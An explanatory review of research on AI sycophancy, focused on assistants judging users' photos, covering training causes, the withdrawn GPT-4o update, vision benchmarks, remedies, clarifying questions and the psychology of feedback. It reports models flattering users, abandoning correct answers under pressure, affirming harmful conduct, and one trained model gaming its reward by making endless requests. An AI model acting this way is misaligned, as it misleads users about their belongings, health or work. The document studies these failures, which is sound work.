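Researchers use the word sycophancy for several behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted these behaviours by whether the model favours the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through omission, framing and tone. Suppose a potter sends a photo of a mug with a crack in the handle and calls the crack a mark in the glaze.

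| Behaviour | What the assistant might reply | Papers that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | "Yes, that's only the glaze." | 44 |
| Praising too much | "You have a rare gift." | 12 |
| Withholding criticism to spare feelings | It admires the colour and never mentions the crack. | 5 |

The potter would find the third behaviour the hardest to notice, because every sentence in the reply may be true. It is also the least studied.

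A model can do well on one kind of sycophancy and badly on another. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on a test of how models protect a user's self-image. They also cite an experiment in which researchers could adjust a model's agreement and its praise separately.

They also surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophancy, but they were divided over softening feedback and avoiding criticism. Part of that disagreement seems reasonable. Telling the potter gently about the crack is kind, but not mentioning it could lead someone to pour boiling water into a mug whose handle is about to break off.

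### How training can reward agreement

Much of the later research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then asked again with one sentence added, such as "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". They used GPT-4 to judge whether the new feedback was more positive than the original.

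The assistants often gave the same text more positive feedback when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

These assistants had all learned partly from human preferences. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. The assistant then writes practice answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with its users.

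To find out whether people do choose such answers, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that people seem to give that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

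Newer evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including the one from Anthropic. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in a second collection and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right. But in the second collection it reached 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals and relationships, so people do sometimes reward agreement when the user is wrong.

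Training with AI judges can also teach a model to agree with users. When researchers asked Claude to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", its criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised values of this kind, and compared it with versions trained on the opposite criteria. The versions trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often after 10 training steps, and 2.95 points more often after 1,000. The gap was still small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but it grew steadily with training.

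### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment didn't come from a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

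The usual checks missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

In its first post about the withdrawal, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Photo questions are especially prone to this problem. A plant owner can give a thumbs-up to "it only needs water" within seconds, but the roots may take weeks to show that the answer was wrong.

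### When the evidence is an image

A photo could protect against sycophancy, because the model can check what the user says against the picture. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MM-SY, 1,500 simple questions about photos across ten tasks, such as naming a colour or counting objects. After the model picked the correct answer from four choices, the user asked it to switch to a wrong one. The user phrased the request as a suggestion, a polite correction or a blunt demand.

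GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023, changed about 31% of its correct answers after a suggestion or a polite correction from the user, and 56.8% after a demand. An early Gemini model changed about 50% after the milder prompts and 78.9% after a demand. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, changed at least 89% whatever the tone. On colour questions, which matter for judging leaves and rashes, GPT-4V changed 65.3% of its correct answers when the user insisted. Repeating the demand up to five times raised the rate by less than five percentage points in the three models tested.

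A user's opinion also seems to sway models more easily about images than about text. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about images with their answers about written descriptions of the same images. When a user added an opinion, GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers about images and 7.5% of its answers about descriptions. For the largest InternVL2 model, the figures were 13.1% and 0.1%.

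The descriptions stated the answer, so the text version was also easier for most models. GPT-4o allows a fairer comparison because it scored about the same on both versions before the user gave an opinion. But the count of changed answers includes improvements, so not every change was sycophantic.

Shrinking the images made models somewhat easier to sway. At one-sixteenth of the original resolution, InternVL2-8B's rate of changed answers rose from 19.5% to 22.2%. A careful person would also rely more on the owner's words when the photo was poor, so this shift isn't necessarily a fault. But an app that sends a model small images may give the owner's opinion more influence.

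A judge should accept good corrections and resist bad ones. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both, using 2,003 questions about 751 images, many chosen to be confusing. Each model answered without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one.

| Model | Right all three times | Right, then wrong after a wrong hint | Wrong, then right after a correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
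| GPT-5 | 66% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 8% | 13% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 47% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37% | 13% | 14% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 24% | 23% | 24% |

These figures are shares of all the questions. GPT-5 was right 73% of the time without a hint, so wrong hints spoiled about 7% of its right answers, while correct hints fixed about 41% of its wrong ones. For Janus-Pro, a small open model, wrong hints spoiled nearly half of the right answers and correct hints fixed nearly half of the wrong ones. GPT-5 was far better at telling good hints from bad ones, although part of the difference may be because a model is less sure of the answers it gets wrong.

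Hints had the most influence on puzzles. Qwen-VL-Max solved 43% of them without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one, so when given a hint, it almost always repeated what the user said.

### When the description changes too

In *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues examined models' written reasoning as well as their answers. They gave five models questions about pathology images, clocks, mathematical figures and scenes involving stereotypes. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly on its own, then had a user put forward a wrong answer in one of five ways.

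Models adopted the wrong answer most often, 57.9% of the time on average, when the user simply stated it as fact. They adopted it 45.1% of the time when the user claimed authority, 39.8% when the user said that other people agreed, 30.2% when the user stated it as a belief, and 24.0% when the user expressed strong conviction. Rewording the messages left the first two in the same order but blurred the differences among some of the others. A flat statement may work well because it resembles a fact supplied with the question, which a model has good reason to use.

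The models differed greatly in how often they gave way. Gemini 3 Flash did so 17.0% of the time and Mistral Small 4 did so 59.6% of the time. When the user objected only after the model had answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way more often (51.2%, up from 40.1%), but Grok 4.2 gave way much less often (10.8%, down from 36.9%).

Pressure also affected how models described images. Islam and colleagues used three of the five tested models as judges to find where each line of reasoning first shifted towards the user's view. For pathology images, the first change in some models was a different description of the image, while in others it was deference to the user. This part of the study is exploratory, since people and AI judges agreed less about where the change began than about whether it had happened. The same pattern seemed stronger for clocks, but no model had read more than 17 clocks correctly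 to begin with.

If the finding holds, an owner can't rely on the assistant's description as an independent check on its verdict. When an owner insists that the spots on a leaf are dirt, the assistant may change its description so that they sound like dirt.

The researchers also put a model's original, correct reasoning back while leaving the user's claim in place. In the hardest cases, this restored 79.2% of the correct answers to math questions but only 31.4% of those about pathology images. Judging a skin lesion or a leaf is probably more like the pathology task, so asking for a description first may help without fully protecting the verdict.

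### Which words matter most

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion, using about 42,000 factual questions and 14 open models. The tests used only text, so the results may not carry over to photos.

The most harmful wording presented a wrong opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It lowered average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Attributing the opinion to an expert in the field had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. Opinions the user sounded unsure about had the least influence. The shared wording may exaggerate the problem, because a model could read "what do we think" as a request to repeat the group's view.

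Telling the assistant how much depended on its answer made little difference. Accuracy differed by at most 4 points between "Your response will be used for a very important project" and "I'm just curious about it". Claims about the user's own expertise changed accuracy by at most 2 points. So "my vet said it's a fatty lump" might sway an assistant more than "I'm a vet nurse and I think it's a fatty lump", and it should if the vet has examined the dog.

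Opinions also affected the models' confidence, measured by the probabilities they assigned to their own answers. On the hardest questions, even a wrong opinion tended to raise confidence. An owner's guess could therefore make an assistant sound surer on the questions it is least able to answer correctly.

Words from an earlier conversation may influence an answer, because many assistants store facts about their users and add them to new questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and contained more detail than an assistant might have stored, but a saved profile describing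 the user as a keen gardener could plausibly make a model less likely to say that the user had overwatered a plant.

The same study found that models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. Owners may therefore want to add "Tell me if I'm wrong", though the messages also differed in other ways.

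### What agreement does to people

The best-known evidence about effects on users concerns personal advice, not photos. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone.

In their experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and preferred its answers. If photo questions work the same way, an owner's satisfaction is a poor sign that a verdict was honest. The effect on beliefs may be weaker for a plant or a ceiling, since the owner eventually sees the plant die or the damp patch spread, whereas someone told that a mediocre painting is brilliant gets no comparable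 correction.

### Remedies and stubborn models

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to stand firm. Li and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to be confident and defend what is right, but this had only a small effect. Training on examples worked much better, but it also made the model reject corrections when the user was right. Pi and colleagues found the same side effect in another small model, Qwen2-VL-7B.

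| Model | Remedy | Abandoned a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Instruction to stand firm | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Training on example replies | 25.4% | 42.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Training on example replies | 0.6% | 6.2% |
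| Qwen2-VL-7B | Training to reflect first | 3.5% | 28.9% |

The two models were given different tests, so only rows for the same model are comparable. After training on pairs of replies, LLaVA-1.5 almost never changed its answer when challenged, but it would also have ignored nearly every owner who pointed out a real mistake.

The 98.6% at the start was not a sign of good judgement either, because the untrained LLaVA-1.5 found the right answer only 3.0% of the time when the user said its answer was wrong without correcting it. It had been deferring to the user, whether the user was right or wrong. Training doesn't have to make a model stubborn, though. In InternVL-1.5, a larger model, training on pairs cut the share of abandoned right answers from 90.6% to 13.2%, and the model became slightly better at correcting itself without being given the answer.

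The last row of the table shows a more balanced result. Pi and colleagues trained the model to describe the image in words and consider whether the user's remark was misleading or corrective before answering. This took about three and a half times as long. When the untrained model was simply told to follow the same steps, it abandoned 35.1% of its right answers, so a prompt alone may not reproduce the benefit of training.

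Li and colleagues also tried increasing the weight that LLaVA-1.5's later layers gave to the image. Without retraining, this lowered the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 94.6% to 64.4%, and the model still accepted 67.0% of valid corrections. All these remedies were tested on models that are now old, and the strongest assistants of late 2026 may need different ones.

Owners can put less pressure on an assistant by reporting facts and leaving out their preferred answer. "This mole has grown since May. What could it be?" keeps the useful evidence and asks an open question. However, the assistant then can't benefit from a correct guess, and PENDULUM showed that correct hints help. An owner with a good reason for a guess can give the reason instead, such as "the soil was dry a finger deep".

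### Attachment without an opinion

Suppose someone sends a photo of a dying fern and writes "this was my mother's, and she died in March". The message makes bad news harder to give, even though the owner hasn't offered an opinion about the fern or asked for reassurance.

None of the visual tests measured how such a message changes an answer. In MM-SY, PENDULUM and the tests by Islam and colleagues and Pi and colleagues, the user proposed or rejected an answer. The "important project" in the study by Seo and colleagues raised the practical stakes but gave the user no emotional reason to want a particular result. The closest evidence is from 2023, when the sentence "I wrote the poem" changed models' feedback without stating an opinion, but that test used text and much older models.

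To test whether an owner's words change the verdict, a researcher could send the same photo twice, once with "this is a fern" and once with "this was my mother's fern", then compare the findings and the verdicts separately. A gentler tone in the second reply would be reasonable. If the assistant also found fewer dead fronds or gave the fern better odds of recovery, the owner's attachment would have changed its judgement of the plant.

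## When to ask for another photo, a fact or a test

Someone who photographs a dying fern usually knows how often they water it, and an assistant can find out by asking. It can ask before answering, answer without asking, or give a provisional answer while asking. The best choice depends on how much the owner's reply could change the advice, how much of the owner's time the question would take, and how long it would delay the advice.

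### What one question is worth

In the example of the yellowing houseplant, the illustrative probabilities after seeing the photo were 0.54 for too much water, 0.32 for too little nitrogen and 0.14 for too little light. Suppose the assistant asks whether the soil is still wet a week after watering. It usually is if the plant is overwatered, and sometimes is if the plant gets too little light, because it then uses water slowly.

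| Cause | After the photo | Chance of a "yes" | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much water | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Too little nitrogen | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Too little light | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The assistant should name overwatering after a "yes" and nitrogen after a "no". This raises its chance of naming the right cause from 54% to about 74% (0.54 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.486 + 0.256 = 0.742).

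Some questions change the probabilities without changing the assistant's best guess. Suppose the assistant asks whether the plant has dropped any leaves, and the chance of a "yes" is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 under the three causes. The probability of overwatering becomes 0.59 after a "yes" and 0.45 after a "no". Overwatering is the best guess either way, so the assistant will be right 54% of the time whether it asks or not.

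Let V be how much better off the owner is with the right cause than with a wrong one, and c the cost of answering the question, including any delay. The question about the soil is worth asking when

0.20 × V > c.

If the right answer would save a $30 plant and a wrong one would lose it, a question that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a right answer is worth up to $6 of the owner's trouble. Pushing a finger into the soil is far less trouble than that, but an owner who watered yesterday has to wait nearly a week to find out, and rotting roots get worse in the meantime. Even a perfect test could add only 46 points, so a laboratory test wouldn't be worth more than about $14 for this plant. If one owner in five doesn't know how wet the soil is, the question adds only 16 points.

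### Answering while asking

An assistant can often avoid waiting for an answer by covering both possibilities in one message: "If the soil is still wet a week after you water, water less. If it has dried out, try a houseplant fertiliser." The owner can then check the soil and act on the result without writing back. This works for one question with two possible answers, but three such questions would produce eight combinations, and few people would read them all.

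Asking first makes more sense when the advised action is hard to undo, like cutting back a shrub or gluing a broken vase. In an emergency, the assistant should give the advice first. The owner of a male cat that is straining without passing urine needs to hear "go to a vet now" before any questions about the cat's diet.

The advice should also come first when no reply could change it. In the earlier example of a mole with a 2% chance of being cancer, a report of recent growth raised the risk to about 7.5%. If 40% of people with a cancerous mole report growth and 10% of people with a harmless one do, a "no" lowers the risk only to about 1.3%. Both risks are above the illustrative 0.5% threshold for seeing a doctor, so the assistant should recommend a visit without waiting for an answer. It can still ask about growth, because the answer affects how soon the person should go.

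### How well models know when to ask

The multi-turn part of MIRAGE tests this decision on conversations from Ask Extension. The model reads a conversation that ends with a message from the user, along with up to three photos. It must decide whether to ask a clarifying question or answer, and then write the message. By Dongre and colleagues' definition, the model should ask if a fact essential to the user's goal is missing, and otherwise answer.

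The researchers used users' later replies to identify which facts had been missing. When a user answered an expert's question, the answer gave a fact that the expert had lacked. A language model then turned each conversation into a test case with a list of known and missing facts, a correct decision and a sample reply, and people checked some of the cases. The correct decision was "clarify" in 56.6% of the 861 cases.

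GPT-4o did best, choosing correctly 63.0% of the time, or 65.5% when told to reason step by step. That is only modestly better than always choosing "clarify". A simple statistical classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 69.8%, though it had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When the researchers also gave the classifier the list of known and missing facts, it reached 89.3%, and a fixed rule applied to that list was right 98.5% of the time, so the hard part is evidently noticing that something is missing.

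A model can also decide correctly to ask and then ask the wrong thing. AI judges found GPT-4o's message relevant to the user's goal 70.8% of the time when the right decision was to clarify, and 77.1% of the time when it was to respond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the right decision 57.8% of the time, but the judges found only about 24% of its messages relevant. These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions.

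Neither label covers a provisional answer, which experts sometimes give. One user wrote about a 25-year-old dogwood with peeling bark and dying branches. The expert replied that the problem was hard to identify from the photos but looked like a fungal canker, recommended pruning the infected branches, and invited the user to write back if that didn't sound right.

The labels are also open to question. Later in the same conversation, the user asked whether to give the dogwood the dose of fertiliser that a garden centre had recommended. The test case lists no missing facts, and its sample reply approves the dose, although nobody had tested the soil and the expert had warned against too much fertiliser.

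### Looking harder at the same photo

Before asking the owner anything, an assistant can examine the photo more closely or look things up. *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 8,188 single-exchange questions from MIRAGE. A model could crop or zoom into the photo, search a collection of agricultural facts and similar cases, look up possible causes and find advice on treatment. It had at most five steps, including its final answer, and could not ask the user questions.

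GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well its recommendation matched the expert's. It also scored the process from 0 to 6 on whether the model had gathered useful evidence efficiently and based its answer on it. Two agricultural experts scored 40 of the attempts and largely agreed with each other. One expert's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.90 for answers and 0.82 for process.

| Model | Answer (out of 4) | Process (out of 6) | Average steps |
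|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.63 | 4.41 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 1.70 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.72 | 3.01 | 4.73 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, scored highest and took the fewest steps. Allowing more steps didn't improve the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They scored 1.68 with a limit of three steps, 1.44 with five and 1.55 with seven. Zooming and cropping alone raised its answer score from 1.27 to 1.39, while searching for facts and similar cases raised it to 1.57. Zooming can't reveal anything the camera didn't record, but it may also have helped less because a small model uses the tools badly.

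The separate scores show that a right answer can rest on poor evidence. In 13.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts, the answer was adequate but the process was not, and in 4.3% it was the other way round. One user asked about a decades-old hazelnut tree with dying branches. The model spent three of its five steps checking the image file, zooming in and drawing a box around the damage. It then looked up the disease and correctly named eastern filbert blight, but never looked up the treatment. It recommended fungicides, which the expert had advised against for a mature tree with so much damage.

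In another case, a user asked whether red and white bumps on maple leaves needed treatment. The model zoomed in on the bumps, looked up the likely cause and correctly said they were harmless galls. The photo and a reference source were enough, so asking the user a question would only have wasted time.

### Guiding someone to a better photo

When a photo isn't good enough to answer the question, the assistant has to recognise this and explain what to change. In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 821 questions about photos taken by blind people, who often can't tell whether an object is in the frame. Moving the camera could help answer the question in 291 cases and would not help in 230. In the other 300, the photo was already good enough. The model had to choose left, right, up, down, "leave it unchanged" or "none of the other options".

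GPT-4o was right 60% of the time overall, but only 19% when the camera needed to move, barely better than guessing among six options. It often chose the opposite of the correct direction. The open models rarely suggested moving the camera.

The researchers then made training examples from good photos. They cropped away part of the object until a model could no longer answer the question, and used the direction of the missing part as the correct answer. Training on these raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on cases where the camera needed to move from 1% to as much as 52%. The test covers only camera direction, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell someone to step closer, turn on a light or photograph the underside of a leaf.

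*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of help. It tested 22 models in seven situations, such as an object hidden behind blocks, a product seen from an unhelpful angle and a blurred picture. The model could answer, decline or choose a request, such as asking for the blocks to be moved, and a valid request brought up a new picture. On average, the models were right 79.8% of the time when they had a clear view from the start, but only about 17.5% of the time when they had to ask for it. GPT-5.2 got none of the hidden objects right because it almost never asked anyone to move the blocks.

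Models that asked more often could not necessarily identify what would help. When De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a drawing, one model chose a request 49% of the time, up from 37%. Hints made models ask more, but raised their average accuracy only to 25.8%. In 16% of cases, the models kept asking until they ran out of turns.

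Training worked better, as long as a request earned less than a right answer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and 0.75 for a valid request. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 38.6%, with 1.2 requests per case, and it also improved in situations it hadn't trained on. When a request earned a full point, the model made 15.1 requests per case and rarely gave a right answer. It had learned to ask without regard for the user's time, as if c in the formula above were zero.

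Taking another photo can be a lot of work for the user. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports how 86 blind and low-vision people use AI to identify products. Most (62.8%) usually needed two or three photos, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. Only six were very or extremely confident that they knew why a rejected photo wasn't good enough. One said that calling a photo poor isn't enough and that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Sighted owners can retake a photo faster, but they may be just as unsure what the assistant needs to see.

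A better model would make some retakes unnecessary. Garg and colleagues also tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of the products in clean photos but 75% in photos that were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. The researchers kept only photos in which people could still identify the product, so these errors were due to the models' limits.

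When an assistant asks for another photo, it should say what to photograph, how to take the photo, and what it would use the photo to check. For example, "Turn over one of the yellow leaves and photograph the underside in daylight, so I can check for mites" is more useful than "Please send a clearer photo", which includes none of these details.

### The next step for each kind of object

The best request depends on the object and the problem. The table gives a typical case of each kind.

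| Case | Most useful second photo | Most useful question | Test that no photo replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houseplant with yellow leaves | The whole plant with its pot, saucer and nearest window | Is the soil still wet a week after watering? | Sliding the plant out of its pot to feel and smell the roots |
| Mole | An older photo of the same mole | Has it changed, bled or started to itch? | A doctor's examination with a dermatoscope, and a biopsy if it looks suspicious |
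| Lump on a dog | A close-up with the fur parted and a ruler beside the lump | When did you first notice it, and has it grown? | A needle sample under a microscope |
| Patched ceiling with a new stain | The whole ceiling, including any pipes and outside walls | Does the stain grow after rain, or after someone uses the shower upstairs? | A moisture meter, and opening up the ceiling if it is still wet |
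| Portrait | The person or picture that the painter worked from | What were you trying to achieve? | Seeing the canvas itself, at full size and in good light |

Asking for a fact is usually the best place to start, because the owner can often answer from memory. The answer may also include something no new photo could show, like the painter's aim or the timing of a leak. If someone with a worrying mole has no older photo of it, the assistant shouldn't suggest that they take one now and compare it in a few months instead of seeing a doctor.

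Getting a better photo can also be dangerous. An assistant shouldn't ask the owner to take the cover off a socket to photograph the wires, or ask anyone to climb a ladder for a closer view of a roof. An electrician or a roofer can look safely and carry out the test during the same visit.

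## Giving the verdict to someone who cares about the thing

An assistant with a good photo, the relevant facts and a test result still has to tell someone that their plant is dying or their shelf is unsafe. That person may have spent months on it or inherited it from a parent. The wording can affect whether they accept the finding and what they do about it.

### What attachment does to judgement

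People tend to overrate things they have made. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012, after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. In one experiment, participants folded origami cranes or frogs, then bid their own money to keep them. The makers bid 23 cents on average. People who had folded nothing bid 5 cents for the same amateur origami and 27 cents for origami by experts, so the makers valued their own work almost as highly as others valued expert work. The makers also expected other people to share their opinion, which suggests that they misjudged the quality and weren't just sentimental.

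People seem to value something they made more if they got to finish it. People who assembled a whole IKEA storage box bid $1.46 for it, while people who had to stop before the last steps bid $0.59.

In experiments in 2018, Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood found the effect in children from about the age of five. It did not depend on how much effort the children put in, and owning the object did not fully explain it. The researchers suggest that people come to see what they make as part of themselves. If so, a painter can easily take a remark about a crooked roof in their painting personally.

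The endowment effect is a similar bias that comes from owning something, whether or not the owner made it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990), students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students without one would pay $2.87. A third group, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. They faced the same choice as the owners, so being short of money can't explain the gap.

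Later work raised doubts about this. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found no gap for mugs when participants answered anonymously and had training and paid practice with the bidding method. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) used similar procedures and found no gap for mugs but did find one for lottery tickets. The effect therefore seems to depend on the object and the procedure, and part of the original gap may have come from people treating the experiment as a negotiation.

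Nobody in these experiments had owned the mug for more than a few minutes. No shop sells a replacement for a plant that belonged to someone's father, so an owner who would refuse $500 for it isn't making a mistake. The experiments also measured prices, not whether attached people overlook faults. The dog owners who underestimated their dogs' weight are better evidence of that, although they may just have had a different idea of a healthy dog.

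An assistant can let the owner alone decide what something means to them, but the owner's feelings don't change what a stranger would pay for it or whether its roots are rotten.

### What feedback does to later work

Feedback often fails to help. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 comparisons from earlier studies, covering 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse than people who received none.

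Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback works when it directs attention to the task and does harm when it directs attention to the self. Their data mostly fit this explanation.

| Kind of feedback | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Shows the change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Includes praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
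| Is designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |

These figures compare different studies, so something other than the feedback may explain part of each difference. Many of the tasks were also simple laboratory exercises, which have clearer right answers than painting or pottery. Still, based on these figures, a comment like "the eyes line up better than in your last portrait, and a guideline would fix the mouth" is probably better than either "you're so talented" or "you have no eye for proportion".

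Excessive praise can also do harm. Eddie Brummelman and colleagues (2014) had 240 children aged 8 to 12 copy a van Gogh painting of wild roses. Each child then got a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful", called it "incredibly beautiful", or gave no praise. The children then chose whether to copy easy pictures or hard ones, from which they would learn more but might make many mistakes.

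Children with low self-esteem were less likely to choose the hard pictures after inflated praise than after ordinary praise. One explanation is that "incredibly beautiful" set a standard they were afraid of missing. Children with high self-esteem took on more challenges after inflated praise. In a separate experiment, adults gave more inflated praise to children they believed had low self-esteem, the group it was most likely to discourage.

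The experiment measured one choice made a few minutes after one note, so it doesn't show that an extra adverb harms a child's drawing in the long run. It also isn't evidence against praise in general, because "beautiful" without the adverb did not have this effect.

### Whether people want candour

People often expect honesty to go worse than it does. In a 2018 study by Emma Levine and Taya Cohen, some participants spent three days being completely honest in every conversation, while others predicted how that would feel. Honesty was more pleasant and less damaging to relationships than the others had predicted. The same was true in the laboratory, including when people gave honest negative feedback to someone close to them. Most of these conversations were between people who knew each other, and an assistant has no such history to soften its words.

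In a study by Nicole Abi-Esber and colleagues (2022), a researcher with a visible smudge of chocolate, lipstick or marker on her face asked passers-by to fill in a survey. Of the 155 people who later said they had noticed the smudge, four had told her. In further experiments, including some with friends, housemates and couples, people underestimated how much the other person wanted feedback, largely because they underestimated how useful it would be. They underestimated this desire less when asked to imagine needing the feedback themselves.

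People may want candour less about a flaw they can't fix than about a smudge they can wipe off in seconds. In a 2022 paper on community standards of deception, Levine found that people tend to consider a lie ethical, and even want to be lied to, when the truth would cause unnecessary harm. For example, telling a bride just before the ceremony that her dress doesn't suit her would hurt her when she can't do anything about it.

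The order of good and bad news also matters. Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny (2014) found that people giving both often preferred to start with the good, while most people receiving both wanted the bad first. Hearing the bad news first left people less worried but also less motivated to change. An assistant therefore has reason to end with the problem when the person needs to act, and with something comforting when nothing can be done. The news in the experiment was about participants' personalities, so the findings may not apply fully to people's belongings, plants or handiwork.

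### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, but it should not tell even white lies or use true statements to create a false impression.

That is stricter than ordinary manners. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz says he follows a similarly strict personal code but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. Anthropic holds Claude to the stricter standard partly because its position and influence differ from any one person's. A model that habitually fibs about scarves would mislead every knitter who sends it a photo of one, not just a single friend.

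OpenAI's older rules were about as strict. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the 27 October version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that white lies told to make someone feel better "are not allowed". In one of its examples, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks if she will forgive him. The model would break the rule by assuring him of her forgiveness, because it can't predict what she will do. When people ask for a critique, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

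Another example in the same document is a haiku about a late-night fast-food meal. The poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a reply that only praises the poem's vivid details because, although nothing in the reply is false, it never mentions the syllables. The approved reply praises the same details, suggests adding a sensory detail such as the warmth of the fries, and notes that the pattern is optional in a modern haiku.

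On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance but kept the default of approaching questions objectively. A user can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

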